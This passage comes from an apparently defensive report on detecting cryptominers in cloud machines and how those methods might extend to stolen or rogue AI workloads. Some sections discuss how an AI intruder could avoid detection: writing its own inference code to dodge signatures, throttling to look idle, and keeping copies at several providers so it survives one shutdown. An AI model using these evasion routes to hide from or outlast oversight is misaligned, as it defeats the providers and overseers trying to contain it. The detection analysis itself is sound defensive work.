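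*MineHunter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea at the entrance to a company or campus network. For each new block, it measures the delay until the next packet on a connection, and it gives a higher score to connections whose packets consistently arrive soon after new blocks. If a connection unrelated to mining receives packets at random, once a minute on average, the chance that one arrives within two seconds after a given block is about 3%. The chance that this happens for ten blocks in a row is less than one in a hundred trillion.

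When Xi and colleagues ran MineHunter on their own samples, it detected 76.5% of ordinary mining and wrongly flagged 9.2% of innocent traffic. Most of the misses were connections with few messages, where packets did not reliably follow new blocks. Detection stayed between 75% and 79% when the researchers disguised the traffic, as expected of a method that ignores content. The false-positive rate is far too high for MineHunter to run alone on a busy network, but it could help confirm a suspicion, especially if an analyst can watch the connection for several hours.

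| Method | If the traffic is encrypted | If a proxy stands in between |
|---|---|---|
| List of pool addresses | Still works | Fails unless the proxy is on the list |
| Reading the messages | Fails | Works if the miner's side of the connection is unencrypted |
| Size, timing and order of packets | Mostly works | Depends on how much the proxy alters the traffic |
| Timing against the blockchain | Still works | Works if the proxy forwards new jobs promptly, as it must to avoid wasted mining |

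### Whether AI software leaves comparable signs

The closest equivalent to hashing a miner's memory pages is hashing the file that holds a model's weights. If the model is published, anyone can compute the hashes in advance. An exact copy would match on thousands or millions of pages, so a chance match is practically impossible.

But weights are easy to alter. People routinely convert them to a lower numerical precision to fit a model on a smaller GPU, which changes practically every page. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the weights. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains only small added matrices, leaves the original file intact if the user keeps the additions separate. A model in training has different weights after every step, so nobody can list its hash in advance.

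Mining software has to compute its results exactly, because the pool checks every one and rejects any that is wrong by a single bit. An AI model still answers almost as well if an intruder rounds all its weights slightly, and there is no constant that the program has to get exactly right. The model's vocabulary, a table that matches pieces of text to numbers, usually stays the same through fine-tuning and changes of precision, so it would make a better signature than the weights. But it would identify a family of models at best, and everyone who uses that family lawfully has the same table.

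The programs that run models are easier to recognise than the weights. Many people use one of a few free packages, such as vLLM, Ollama or llama.cpp, much as thieves use XMRig, and a scanner could match these packages' memory pages by the same method. Google describes scanning the virtual machine's memory, not the GPU's. But the part of a program that runs on the CPU stays in the virtual machine's memory, and Google's list already includes miners that compute on GPUs. An AI system that can write software could avoid these signatures by writing its own program, though that program would be somewhat slower.

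Finding a matrix library reveals much less about what a program is doing. Nearly all AI work on NVIDIA chips goes through CUDA, the company's software for general computing on GPUs, but so do weather models, video tools and some miners. Google's examples of miners include a version of ethminer built for CUDA 10.0.

AI workloads share no network behaviour comparable to the reports that every miner must keep sending to a pool. An intruder who runs a model on stolen machines may download the weights once, perhaps 70 gigabytes from a public site, and never contact that site again. The model's users or tools must still reach it, but they can do so from any address and in any pattern. An agent that relies on a hosted model has to keep contacting the company that hosts the model, and an address list could catch that on a machine with no legitimate reason to use AI. Training can run for days without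 outside contact once the data has arrived. No public event makes unrelated AI workloads send data at the same moment, as a new block does for miners.

One of the network methods Park describes also applies to rogue AI. For malware that hides behind a proxy, he suggests looking for outside connections from machines that never made any before. This check depends only on the machine's history, so it would flag a database server that began downloading model weights as readily as one that began mining. It would be of little use on a machine that an intruder had just created, which has no history.

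### How far a match proves abuse

Even for mining, a match shows that the software is present but not whether its use is permitted. XMRig is a legal program, and a customer may run it as a test or out of curiosity. Google's list also includes Geth, a standard program for taking part in the Ethereum network, which no longer uses mining. So Google advises whoever receives an alert to contact the machine's owner and confirm that the program is a miner before deleting it. That works when the owner is the victim, but Charles Parks, who opened his accounts to mine at the providers' expense, would have vouched for the program.

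A mining match is still strong evidence of stolen computing, since mining in the cloud loses money for anyone who pays for the machines. A match for AI software is much weaker evidence. Suppose a provider has 1,000 GPU machines, 500 customers lawfully run vLLM on one machine each, and an intruder runs it on one more. A perfect signature for vLLM would flag 501 machines, and 500 of the alerts would be false. A more accurate scanner would not help, because the intruder and the customers are running the same program.

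The match becomes informative when the tenant knows which programs should be running. On an online shop's servers, a model-serving program is as unexpected as a miner, and the tenant could ask for an alert on any program outside an approved list. At a company that trains models, the approved list would include nearly everything that a hidden training job needs.

Signatures would work best for model weights that a company has never released. No other cloud customer has a lawful reason to hold those weights, so a match on someone else's machine would be close to proof of theft. The company would have to give cloud providers hashes of the weights in advance, which would reveal almost nothing about the weights, and the providers would have to be willing to scan for matches. The check would still fail if the thief altered the weights or loaded them onto a machine with encrypted memory.

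## Measuring what the hardware does

Encrypting a machine's memory hides a program's instructions, but the chip still has to carry them out, which has measurable effects. Processors count many of these effects themselves. A busy graphics processor draws enough current to produce a magnetic field that a $3 sensor can pick up through the side of the computer. Researchers have used both kinds of measurement to recognise mining without any list of programs or pool addresses. In tests published in 2019 and 2023, these methods detected nearly all the mining, though detection would be harder in a real data centre.

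### What a processor counts

A hardware performance counter is a register, a small store inside the processor, that counts how many times a particular event happens. Engineers use the counters to find out why a program is slow. Common events include completed instructions, wrong guesses about which way a program will branch, and cache misses, which happen when the processor needs data that isn't in its fast on-chip memory (the cache) and has to fetch it from further away.

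*Fight Hardware with Hardware* (Carnà, Ferracci and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways software can use a counter. In counting mode, the counter counts events and software reads the total from time to time. In sampling mode, the counter interrupts the processor whenever it overflows, so software can record what was running at that moment. Sampling gives more detail but interrupts the work more often.

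A processor has few of these registers. *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware: Myth or Fact?* (Zhou, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) reports that an Intel chip can count four events at once and an AMD chip six, out of 196 available on Intel's Skylake generation and 130 on AMD's Bulldozer. A tool that needs more events can count each for part of the time and scale up the result, but this adds error if the program's behaviour changes between counting periods.

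A tenant can read the counters from inside a virtual machine only if the hypervisor passes them on. Foreman (2018), in *A Survey of Cyber Security Countermeasures Using Hardware Performance Counters*, notes that most hypervisors have this option but that it is usually off. The provider can read the real counters from the hypervisor.

Mining suits this method because a miner repeats the same calculation for as long as it runs, triggering hardware events in characteristic proportions. Bitcoin's algorithm mainly exercises the processor's arithmetic, while Monero's makes heavy use of memory. *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues, 2019) plotted the counters for several programs and found differences that were visible by eye. For example, Litecoin mining had an erratic pattern of cache misses, while a Skype call varied most in how often the processor switched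 between programs.

### Miners against ordinary programs

Gangwal and colleagues started from the currencies mined by the ten largest pools, which had 84% of the market in early 2019. Some of these currencies share an algorithm, so the researchers tested one currency per algorithm, 11 in total, including Bitcoin, Monero, Ethereum and Zcash. For comparison, they chose 11 ordinary tasks, most of them demanding. These included video encoding, 3D rendering, a molecular simulation, a machine-learning algorithm, a game, a Netflix film, and a stress test that loads the processor, memory and disk at the same time.

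They ran every program 50 times on each of two laptops, restarting the laptop in between. During each run, they used the Linux tool perf to record 28 events ten times a second for 30 seconds. The operating system counts four of these events itself, and the other 24 shared the processor's few registers. The researchers reduced each event's 300 readings to 12 statistics, such as the mean and variance, giving 336 numbers per recording.

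They then trained two standard classifiers on 90% of the recordings and tested them on the rest, repeating this ten times with different splits. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, was right 100% of the time on one laptop and 99.9% on the other. A support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates two groups, scored 99.9% and 99.0%. Five-second recordings worked about as well as 30-second ones.

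The random forest could also identify which of the 11 currencies a miner was working on with about 98.7% accuracy. When the researchers trained it on one Bitcoin mining program and tested it on another, accuracy stayed at 99.7% or higher, so the method recognises the calculation rather than the particular program. Rebuilding a miner to change its memory pages would not help a thief avoid detection by this method.

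The profiles worked on another computer with the same processor model, but not on a different model. Gangwal and colleagues think collecting more data would solve this, since manufacturers release a limited number of chip models. They tested only CPUs. They expected NVIDIA's profiling tool, nvprof, to supply similar counts for GPUs, but left testing that for later.

Monero has also changed its algorithm since the study, which used CryptoNight. It now uses RandomX, which runs randomly generated programs and so has no fixed sequence of instructions. The average mix of instructions may still be stable. At the speed assumed in the earlier cost example, one thread computes about 1,500 hashes in five seconds, and much of the randomness should cancel out over that many hashes. The 2019 data can't show whether it does.

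Some of the accuracy came from an easy test. When Gangwal and colleagues kept only the least informative 40% of the statistics, the classifier still did well, which suggests that the miners differed from the 11 ordinary programs in almost every respect. The classifier had also trained on other recordings of the same programs it was tested on, so the results don't show how it would handle an innocent program it hadn't seen. Each laptop supplied 550 recordings of innocent programs, so even zero false alarms would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about one in 200.

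### Why the same counters did badly against malware

Counters had looked promising against malicious software in general. Demme and colleagues (2013), in *On the Feasibility of Online Malware Detection*, reported that counter readings could identify malware, including minor variations on a known family. Zhou and colleagues tested the claim on 1,924 programs, half of them malicious, and used no program in both training and testing. They argue that recognizing a program the detector has already trained on doesn't require machine learning, because a hash of the file would identify it.

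Under that rule, the best of six classifiers reached an F1 score of 81%. This score combines the detection rate with the share of alerts that are correct. More than a fifth of the alerts were false, which Zhou and colleagues equate to 264 harmless programs flagged on a standard installation of Windows 7. They also built ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, into the text editor Notepad++. None of the classifiers detected the modified editor, even those trained on Notepad++ and the ransomware separately.

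They explain that counters contain no information about intent. Ransomware and privacy software both encrypt files. The difference is who holds the key, which doesn't affect any event in the processor.

This objection is weaker for mining, because a detector only has to recognise a type of calculation that nobody has a commercial reason to run on a rented machine at their own expense. It applies fully to AI, because a stolen copy of a model performs the same matrix multiplications as a licensed copy. Counters, like signatures for AI software, therefore help only where nobody should be running a model.

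The counts are also unreliable. Zhou and colleagues ran two benchmark programs ten times each on a physical machine and in a virtual machine on the same hardware. No event gave identical readings in both, and for most events the two sets of readings were only weakly correlated. A profile recorded on a laptop may therefore be useless inside a cloud machine.

A year later, Das, Werner and colleagues pointed out in *The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security* that there had been little systematic study of how best to use the counters. Counts can vary even between runs of the same program on the same machine. For instance, a signal from the network card makes the processor interrupt the program to run other instructions. If the monitoring software doesn't separate the counts each time the processor switches programs, it adds one program's events to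 another's total.

Researchers kept using counters after these critiques, but more cautiously. Carnà and colleagues acknowledge that their detector, which looks for programs spying on others through the cache, will sometimes be wrong. It therefore limits a suspected program's processor time or turns on extra protections against it, rather than killing it. Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *A Cautionary Tale*, say that many researchers who read their first paper have since avoided the faults it described.

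Some of the faults matter less for mining because a miner runs for hours. An hour of mining gives 720 five-second recordings, whereas malware that copies a password file and exits may leave only a few seconds of readings. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of recordings at random. Acting on every flag would produce about seven false alarms an hour for each innocent program, but requiring ten flags in a row would practically eliminate them. Having few registers also matters less, because the tool can measure different events in turn while the program's behaviour stays the same.

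Recording for longer doesn't correct errors that repeat. If the readings in a virtual machine differ consistently from those in the training data, an hour of them is as misleading as five seconds. The classifier would also flag every recording of an innocent program that resembles mining, perhaps one that checks the hashes of a large archive. Only a test on innocent programs absent from the classifier's training data would show how common such programs are, and Gangwal and colleagues did not run one.

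### Detecting GPU mining from outside the machine

*MagTracer* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) detects mining on GPUs by measuring magnetism instead of reading counters. A GPU can draw up to 30 amperes while mining, and the current in its power cables rises and falls with the work. The researchers fixed a magnetic sensor to the outside of the computer's case and connected it to a Raspberry Pi, a small separate computer.

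On one NVIDIA model, the GTX 1080 Ti, mining produced a sharp peak at about 1,500 cycles a second that was absent during AI training, 3D graphics, video decoding and a physics simulation. The peak comes from the way a GPU works through hashes in batches. This chip has 28 processing units, and each has room for about 800 threads that compute one hash each, so a batch is about 22,400 hashes. At 33 million hashes a second, the chip completes

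33,000,000 ÷ 22,400 ≈ 1,473 batches a second,

and the magnetic signal pulses with each batch. MagTracer can therefore work out from a chip's published specifications roughly where its peak should be, which cut false alarms from 2.4% to 0.3%. The GPU algorithm that the researchers studied alternates between heavy arithmetic and reading from memory. When they removed either part, the peak disappeared.

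MagTracer was tested on 14 consumer GPUs, with about 19,000 one-second recordings of mining and 58,000 recordings of 80 legitimate tasks. Thirty-six of those tasks kept the GPU more than 99% busy, so a simple check for high load would have flagged them. MagTracer detected 98.6% of the mining on average and 92.1% on the worst GPU, with a false-positive rate of 0.69% or less on every GPU. It also detected more than 98% of recordings from each of five mining programs that were not in its training data.

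As in the 2019 study, the recordings of legitimate activity used for testing came from the same tasks as those used for training. Even the average false-positive rate of 0.3% would mean about 270 false alarms a day for each GPU if every flagged one-second recording triggered an alarm, so MagTracer would also need to wait for repeated flags before raising one.

The sensor's main advantage is that it works independently of the computer it monitors, so an intruder with full control of the machine can't switch it off, and encrypted memory doesn't affect it. But someone has to attach a sensor to every machine. The researchers tested single desktop computers, not racks of servers with several GPUs each, and none of the GPUs was a data-centre model such as the T4 or A100 that thieves abused on Azure.

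MagTracer would not help detect stolen AI training, because it is designed to ignore AI training. Thirteen of the 80 innocent tasks were deep-learning training, and its low false-positive rate means it rarely flags them. Recognising AI work requires other measurements, such as the power draw and memory use that a GPU reports.

### The cost of reading the counters

A sensor on the case doesn't slow the machine, but reading counters uses processor time. In *Dynamic Process Isolation*, Schwarzl, Borrello and colleagues (2021) measured this overhead on Cloudflare Workers, which runs small programs for customers, with up to 2,000 tenants sharing one process. They were trying to detect Spectre, not mining. Spectre is an attack that steals another program's data by exploiting the way processors guess ahead. Their monitor read the counters before and after each run of a customer's program, and a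 run takes less than a millisecond on average.

| How the monitor used the counters | Slowdown in the service |
|---|---|
| Through perf, switching the counters on and off for each run | 33% |
| Through perf, reading the values only | 22% |
| Reading the registers directly, with the counters always on | 2% |
| Sampling every wrongly guessed branch | 50% |

Microbenchmarks had given a misleading picture. Sampling slowed a small test program by only 2.3%, but slowed the live service by half.

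A mining detector could read the counters much less often. On the researchers' test machine, one read through the operating system took about 2,000 processor cycles, compared with 37 for a direct read. Reading four counters ten times a second, the rate Gangwal and colleagues used, would take about 80,000 of the processor's roughly three billion cycles per second, or less than 0.01%. Even with the extra work of running a classifier, overhead is a serious objection only when programs are very short.

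The Cloudflare study is also one of the few to measure false alarms on live customers' programs. It compared the number of branches a program completes with a count that reflects how much code it uses, because Spectre attacks typically run a small loop very fast. With the alarm set at a ratio of 1,024, the monitor flagged 21% of innocent programs. At 4,096 it flagged 0.61%, and at 65,536 none. The researchers chose 4,096 and limited the harm from false alarms by moving each flagged program into a separate process, where it keeps running but can't read other tenants' data. Many miners also repeat a small loop, but the test didn't include any.

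### Learning what is normal

A detector trained on miners can recognise only mining. *CloudShield* (He and Lee, 2021) instead trains a model on counter readings from ordinary cloud workloads, such as database queries and video streaming, to predict the next readings. In normal operation, the prediction errors follow a stable pattern. If that pattern changes, another program is probably running on the same processor core.

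A change alone doesn't prove an attack, because operators often give a quiet server extra work. CloudShield therefore pauses the main workload, measures whatever is still running, and compares it with known attacks and with a set of harmless programs that a trusted organisation has certified. He and Lee report that this step cuts false alarms by up to 99.0%. They tested CloudShield on Spectre and related attacks, attacks that spy through the cache, and buffer overflows, which corrupt a program's memory, but not on mining.

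This approach needs no profile of AI work, so in principle it could flag a language model that an intruder installed on a database server as readily as it flags a miner. But it requires each machine or processor core to have one main task that the provider knows about. A provider that rents out general-purpose virtual machines often doesn't know what its customers run, and a newly created machine has no history to compare against. Machine-learning training is also among the main tasks that He and Lee count as ordinary, so hidden training on a company's training servers would match the prediction.

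### Running slowly to avoid notice

A thief can slow a miner down so that its readings look more ordinary. Gangwal and colleagues concede that this might evade their detector, but they assume that thieves will mine as fast as possible rather than lose income. *Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* (2025) still lists such throttling as a weakness of these detectors, and notes that a miner can also distort the readings by running unrelated tasks. It adds that monitoring the counters requires administrator rights.

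The assumption that throttling doesn't pay is doubtful, because a slow miner may go unnoticed for longer. Suppose a thief installs miners on 280 machines of the earlier type that a company already runs. At full speed the miners earn about $40 a day, and using 20% of the processor they earn about $8. If the owner notices the full-speed miners after one day but the slow ones only after 30, the slow miners earn $240, six times as much. Throttling to 20% pays whenever it makes the miners last more than five times as long.

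It works only on machines the owner is already paying for, because the rent on a new machine is the same at any speed and could still set off a cost alert.

Whether a slow miner is hard to detect depends on what the detector measures. A miner that works at full speed for a fifth of each second and sleeps for the rest shows an unremarkable 20% processor use, but it produces about as many cache misses per instruction as one that never sleeps. A detector that uses such ratios for each program should still recognise it. Gangwal and colleagues' detector instead uses counts over fixed intervals, which throttling would change, and they didn't test it on a throttled miner. To alter the ratios, the miner would have to run other calculations as well, which would use up still more of its processor time.

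Xiao and colleagues measured something close to this on a GPU by running other programs alongside the miner. MagTracer still detected more than 96.5% of the mining on average as long as the other programs slowed the miner by less than 79%. So a thief would have to give up about four-fifths of the income before the magnetic signal became much harder to detect.

A detector can limit the damage even if an attacker can evade it by slowing down. Researchers showed that a Spectre attack on Cloudflare Workers could leak up to 120 bits an hour, but they had to slow it to about one bit an hour to stay below the alarm threshold.

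Slowing down may matter less to an intruder running an AI model than to a miner. Suppose a model on a stolen GPU produces 50 tokens (short pieces of text) a second at full speed. At 20% of that speed it would produce 10 a second, or 864,000 a day, enough text for several novels. If the intruder is an AI system that only needs to keep a copy of itself running and send occasional instructions, the lost speed barely matters. It can also pause between tasks without losing income, as a miner would.

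Slowing down hides a running AI model less well than it hides a miner, because the model's weights normally stay in the GPU's memory between requests. A GPU that seems idle may therefore have most of its memory full.

Training is much more sensitive to speed. A job that takes ten days at full speed takes 50 days at 20%, which gives the owner 40 more days to notice a bill, an unfamiliar process or a missing GPU. Even an intruder who doesn't want money has a reason to hurry if the result is worthless until training finishes. A miner who is caught keeps whatever the pool has already paid out, but an intruder whose training run is stopped halfway may have only a poor model, or nothing if they haven't copied the weights elsewhere.

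## Weighing alerts and shutting a workload down

The provider or the tenant has to decide whether to act on each alert. Stolen machines are rare, so most alerts, even from an accurate detector, involve innocent customers. A provider that shut down every flagged machine could do more harm than the miners, and one that checked every alert by hand would need a large staff.

### Why most alerts are false

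Suppose a provider monitors 100,000 machines and thieves have hijacked 10 of them. Its detector has a detection rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%. On average it flags 9.9 of the hijacked machines and about 1,000 of the other 99,990. The share of alerts that are real is

9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 999.9) ≈ 1%.

If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alert, checking them all takes about 168 hours, or a month's work, to find ten miners.

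A higher detection rate would hardly help, because the detector already finds nearly all the miners. The false-positive rate matters far more, and for half the alerts to be real, the detector could flag at most about one in 10,000 machines that aren't running a miner, a hundredth of the rate assumed here.

The provider can also use the detector only where theft is more likely. Suppose 500 of the machines are GPU machines in regions that their tenants had never used before, and five of the ten hijacked machines are among them. The same detector would flag about five hijacked machines and five innocent ones, so about half its alerts would be real, but it would miss the five hijacked machines elsewhere.

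MineShark, the network detector described earlier, had a similar problem in its campus test. Even after filtering, the team confirmed only about one new mining pool for every 300 suspicious addresses.

### Requiring two signals

The provider could wait to act until two detectors flag the same machine. Suppose the second detector has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, meaning that it is no more likely than usual to wrongly flag a machine that the first has wrongly flagged. Together they would flag 9.8 hijacked machines and about 10 innocent ones, so about half the alerts would be real.

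The detectors' errors are rarely independent, because whatever makes an innocent machine look suspicious to one often does the same to the other. A machine that encodes video all day has high processor use and high power draw. The table shows how the example changes when the second detector tends to repeat the first one's mistakes.

| Chance that the second detector also flags an innocent machine that the first flagged | Innocent machines that both flag | Share of alerts that are real |
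|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 10 | 50% |
| 10% | 100 | 9% |
| 50% | 500 | 2% |

Signals from different layers are less likely to be wrong at the same time, as two customers' complaints to Google illustrate. Harrison (2019), in *Project repeatedly suspended*, describes a hobby project that ran a long series of computations, which Google took for mining. The project probably never contacted a mining pool. Hadi (2018), in *Google Cloud project suspended, because of cryptocurrency mining*, ran a relay that passed users' traffic to a mining pool, while the users mined on their own hardware. Neither customer knew for certain what had triggered the suspension, but a rule that required both heavy computing and pool traffic would probably have cleared both.

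The drawback is that a thief then has to evade only one of the two detectors. For example, a miner that connects through a private relay would escape this rule no matter how heavily it used the processor.

Weak signals can be useful in combination. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cloud and SaaS Environments Now Top Targets for Attackers* (2026) describes an intrusion that the security firm Darktrace investigated, in which someone used a stolen account to change email inbox rules and send phishing messages. No single sign was decisive, but together they made the intrusion clear. The case didn't involve mining, and one success can't show how often the same signs appear together in uncompromised accounts.

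High GPU load, full GPU memory and a known model-serving program occur together on any machine that lawfully runs a model, so requiring all three before raising an alert for stolen AI computing would remove few false alarms. A sign that the use may be unauthorised, such as an unfamiliar login or a machine the tenant didn't order, would help more.

### Laboratory scores and real networks

Tekiner and colleagues surveyed detection studies whose classifiers had nearly perfect scores. Most of the false-positive rates they list are between 0.6% and 2.5%. Even at 0.6%, a detector that found 99% of the miners in the example would wrongly flag 600 machines, and fewer than 2% of its alerts would be correct.

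Test samples hide this problem because they contain so many miners. One study used 100 websites that mined and 320 that didn't. On that sample, the example detector would flag 99 mining sites and about three others, so 97% of its alerts would be right. The study reported no false alarms, but with only 320 non-mining sites, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 1%.

Some samples were even smaller, including one study that compared three mining programs with three everyday applications. Another detector, CapJack, was 97% accurate on AWS in one test but 89% in a second, apparently because the second test used a different machine from the one CapJack was trained on.

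Tekiner and colleagues criticise the studies on other grounds. Only five gave the date of their data, although mining websites change often and many stopped mining after Coinhive closed. Most didn't say whether the detector worked while the miner was running or only on samples collected beforehand. Most dealt with mining in web browsers, and only seven covered programs installed on the machine itself, which is how thieves mine in the cloud.

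The survey dates from 2021, and MineShark's ten months on a live campus network are a much better test. But that test measured how well MineShark found pool addresses, not how many of the campus's miners it missed.

### How thieves get in and how quickly they act

Google Cloud's *Threat Horizons Executive Snapshot* (2021) examined 50 customer machines that attackers had recently broken into. The attackers used 86% of them for mining, 10% to scan the internet for other vulnerable systems and 8% to attack other targets. The shares total more than 100% because some machines served several purposes. The sample is small and can include only break-ins that someone noticed. Mining at full speed is easier to notice than one-time copying of a database, so mining's true share was probably lower.

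Google Cloud's March 2026 edition gives no share for mining to compare with the 86% from 2021. Its figures on attackers' aims come from Mandiant's work on major break-ins across several cloud providers in the second half of 2025. Attackers went after data in 73% of these cases and got in through stolen or misused identities in 83%. Companies probably don't often hire investigators to deal with a cryptominer, so these figures don't show that mining has become rare.

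The ways attackers usually break into Google customers' systems have also changed since 2021. In that year's sample, weak or missing passwords and interfaces without authentication accounted for 48% of break-ins, and flaws in third-party software for 26%, according to Neowin's *Google Cloud instances are being hacked to mine crypto*. By the second half of 2025, software flaws had overtaken weak credentials. Google suggests that its tighter default settings may have caused this shift. Responders therefore can't assume that the thief used a stolen password and that changing it will keep the thief out.

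Once inside, thieves act too fast for a person to intervene. In 58% of the 2021 mining cases, the mining program was on the machine within 22 seconds of the break-in, according to SC Media's *Vast majority of compromised Google Cloud Platform instances executed by cryptominers*. Google concluded that scripts had installed the miners. Throughout 2025, its engineers saw attackers install miners and other malicious programs on badly configured machines less than an hour after their creation.

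Attackers also exploit new flaws quickly. Help Net Security's *Suppliers, logins, and AI tools are all becoming attack paths* (2026) reports figures from the security firm CrowdStrike on attacks in the first half of 2026 against flaws with a published working exploit. In 88% of these cases, the attack came within 48 hours of publication. Some attackers used flaws in AI server software to install miners. Google recommends blocking attacks on a new flaw within 24 hours and installing the full patch within 72, so a tenant who meets both targets will still sometimes be too late.

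### How long miners run before someone notices

Google Cloud's 2026 report estimates that organisations with strong monitoring discover intrusions almost immediately, while those without it take days to months. The delays come from missing logs, a lack of detection tools and reliance on the project's owner to notice. The estimate covers all kinds of intrusion, and cryptomining may be easier to notice than spying because it slows the machine or adds to the bill.

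In some of the cases that Tekiner and colleagues collected, outsiders noticed the mining first. The US Department of Defense learned of a miner on its servers during a programme that invited outside researchers to look for security flaws. By then the miner had earned 35.4 Monero coins. At an Italian bank, a security company noticed irregular traffic from the bank's network to a group of hijacked computers, and the cause turned out to be a Bitcoin miner. A news report they cite describes a group that had spent almost two years taking over database servers to mine cryptocurrency, though it may have used any one server for less time. Charles Parks's fraud lasted about eight months.

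We can't tell from these cases how long miners typically run. The cases leave out miners that were never found, and long-running miners are more likely to make the news. If some miners still run unnoticed, the average from discovered cases would also be too low.

### From the alert to the shutdown

A 2026 Google report describes a well-prepared response to a mining attack on one of Google's own test machines, which was running Ray, a program that spreads computing jobs over many machines. Google's standard abuse detection raised a mining alert because the machine was contacting known mining pools and its processor was unusually busy.

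The responders already had permission to investigate anywhere in the organisation. Automated tools copied the machine's disk and recorded which application it ran, when it was created and that it was a test machine. This information pointed to a software flaw and an unsafe firewall rule. File hashes and signatures then identified the miner, while AI agents searched the logs and ruled out weak passwords, configuration errors and password guessing. Engineers confirmed that the attacker had submitted the miner as a job through an interface open to the internet. The tools isolated the machine and cleaned up after collecting the evidence.

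Investigation and containment took less than 60 minutes, compared with days previously, even though the engineers had never investigated Ray before. This is a single case that Google chose to publish, and Google could isolate the machine without affecting customers.

Shutting down a machine destroys whatever is in its memory, but cutting its network connection first gives investigators a chance to examine the memory. A disconnected miner stops earning because it can't submit results to its pool, and its program stays in memory. Isolation would also stop an intruder from using a stolen AI model from outside. A training job might keep running on data already on the machine, but the intruder could not retrieve the result.

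The table shows which steps Google automates and which need people.

| Step | What fixed rules do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the program | Match hashes, signatures and pool addresses | Confirm the cause and judge unclear cases |
| Revoke credentials | By default, disable a service account key (a program's login) that Google finds exposed in public | Replace the key and look for other stolen credentials |
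| Preserve evidence | Copy the disk and collect logs | Set up access beforehand |
| Isolate the machine | Act at once in test environments | Approve the step in production, where customers depend on the machine |
| Close the way in | Block known attacks at the edge of the network | Repair the software or settings |

For production machines, Google recommends human approval because shutting one down can do as much damage as the attack.

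### When the provider shuts down the wrong customer

That recommendation concerns tenants' own response systems. As a provider, Google can also suspend a whole project. Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines* say that a suspension shuts down existing workloads and locks users out. Google emails the owner instructions for appealing and marks the project for deletion after nine months.

Google bans mining on free trials and otherwise requires prior written approval. This makes mining much easier to act on than AI work. Google doesn't have to find out whether the tenant or a thief started an unapproved miner, because either would be breaking the rules. It can't apply the same rule to language models, because many customers rent GPUs to run them.

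By Harrison's account, Google suspended his project four times because a rule kept making the same mistake. He appealed each time and got the project back two days later, but it ran for only a week between suspensions, so it was unavailable for about two days in every nine. Google was apparently not using the result of one appeal to avoid the next suspension.

Other complaints describe the damage from shutdowns. Hadi lost access to his production database without a chance to copy the data. In *Project suspended for alleged crypto mining*, the makers of a web app for live events say they were locked out of the logs and security settings they needed to look for a break-in. But the first step in Google Cloud's instructions for a mining alert is to review the project's activity in the logs.

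A suspension may also affect the victim of a theft. *Appeal — GCP Project bibi-3817.. suspended after API key abuse* (2026) is by a developer who had accidentally published a Gemini key. Thieves used the key to run up about $1,924 in charges overnight on a project that normally cost at most $5 a day, and Google suspended the project.

Complaints about mistaken suspensions are unverified accounts from customers who wanted their projects back, and some may have had a miner without knowing it. In *VM Suspended for mining cryptocurrency* (2018), the owner of a simple web server got it back and was given 48 hours to fix the problem, but found nothing in the logs. Complaints alone can't show what share of suspensions are mistakes.

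Whether to suspend automatically depends on the cost of each kind of error. Suppose a wrongful suspension costs an innocent customer $1,000, and suspending a real miner a day earlier saves that day's rent. For one machine at $14.69 a day, suspension is worthwhile only if the alert is more than 98.6% likely to be right. For 280 machines at about $4,100 a day, a 20% likelihood is enough. Only 1% of alerts from the single detector in the first example are real, so it meets neither threshold, but the independent pair meets the second.

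An AI system doing serious damage would justify action on weaker evidence. Under the same assumptions, if leaving it running would cost more than $99,000, a 1% chance that a workload was such a system would be enough. But if the provider acted at 1%, 99 of every 100 customers affected would be innocent, so it would need a much faster appeal than Harrison's two days, or a milder first step, such as isolating the machine while someone checks.

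### Why a miner can come back

Removing the mining program doesn't close the hole the thief used to get in, and a script can return through it within seconds. Stopping the machine may not be enough either, because cloud customers often use auto-scaling groups, which keep a set number of machines running and replace any that fail. If a responder deletes a machine but leaves its group running, the group may start another from the same template. The thieves of November 2025 set up 14 such groups. Google warns that cloud controls of this kind can automatically undo a responder's work and expose the machine to attack again.

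Thieves can also change the settings that new machines start from. In a 2025 theft that Google attributes to a North Korean group, the intruders altered a cryptocurrency company's setup so that each new container (a packaged program with its own files) downloaded a backdoor when it started. A lasting repair has to correct these settings, replace the stolen credentials and fix the original flaw. People do much of this work because they have to decide which parts of the system are legitimate.

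### Whether containment needs software that plans for itself

None of the mining cases above needed a defender that set its own goals or pursued an intruder from one system to another. In the Ray case, AI agents helped interpret logs, but engineers had designed the steps from alert to isolation in advance, and the rest of the work relied on signatures and standard tools.

Containment is simple because the provider controls the physical machine. Once the provider finds a miner, stopping the virtual machine ends the mining. The thief may start again with another account, but the provider can repeat the same steps for each new machine.

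A thief who changes methods is harder to stop. Google's 2021 snapshot describes fraudsters who used free cloud credits to inflate YouTube view counts. When Google's abuse team shut them down, the fraudsters quickly moved to projects from Qwiklabs, a training service, and the team changed its methods in response. The people on the team adapted fast enough against fraudsters who also moved at human speed, but they might be too slow against an AI system that moved in seconds.

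Software that could pursue such an intruder would need broad permissions across many accounts, which would make its credentials valuable to a thief. Google advises requiring a second person's approval before anyone terminates machines, deletes disk copies or clears logs. Waiting for this approval would make autonomous software much slower to respond, but without it a mistake could shut down many innocent customers' workloads at once.

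Mining cases provide little evidence on this choice because miners don't usually resist a shutdown in any sophisticated way. A rogue AI with copies at several providers could keep running after one provider stopped its machines. The other providers would still need to find the copies on their own machines, which depends on detection and on companies sharing information. Once a provider found a copy, it could shut the copy down with the same fixed steps it would use for a miner.

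## Spotting stolen AI inference

A cloud provider can ban unapproved mining but not AI models, so it has to tell stolen inference from paid use. A thief can use a customer's credentials to run a hosted model ("stolen calls") or install a model on the victim's machines (a "planted model"). Investigators have published much more about stolen calls, probably because the bills are so large that victims ask for help.

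### How stolen calls became a business

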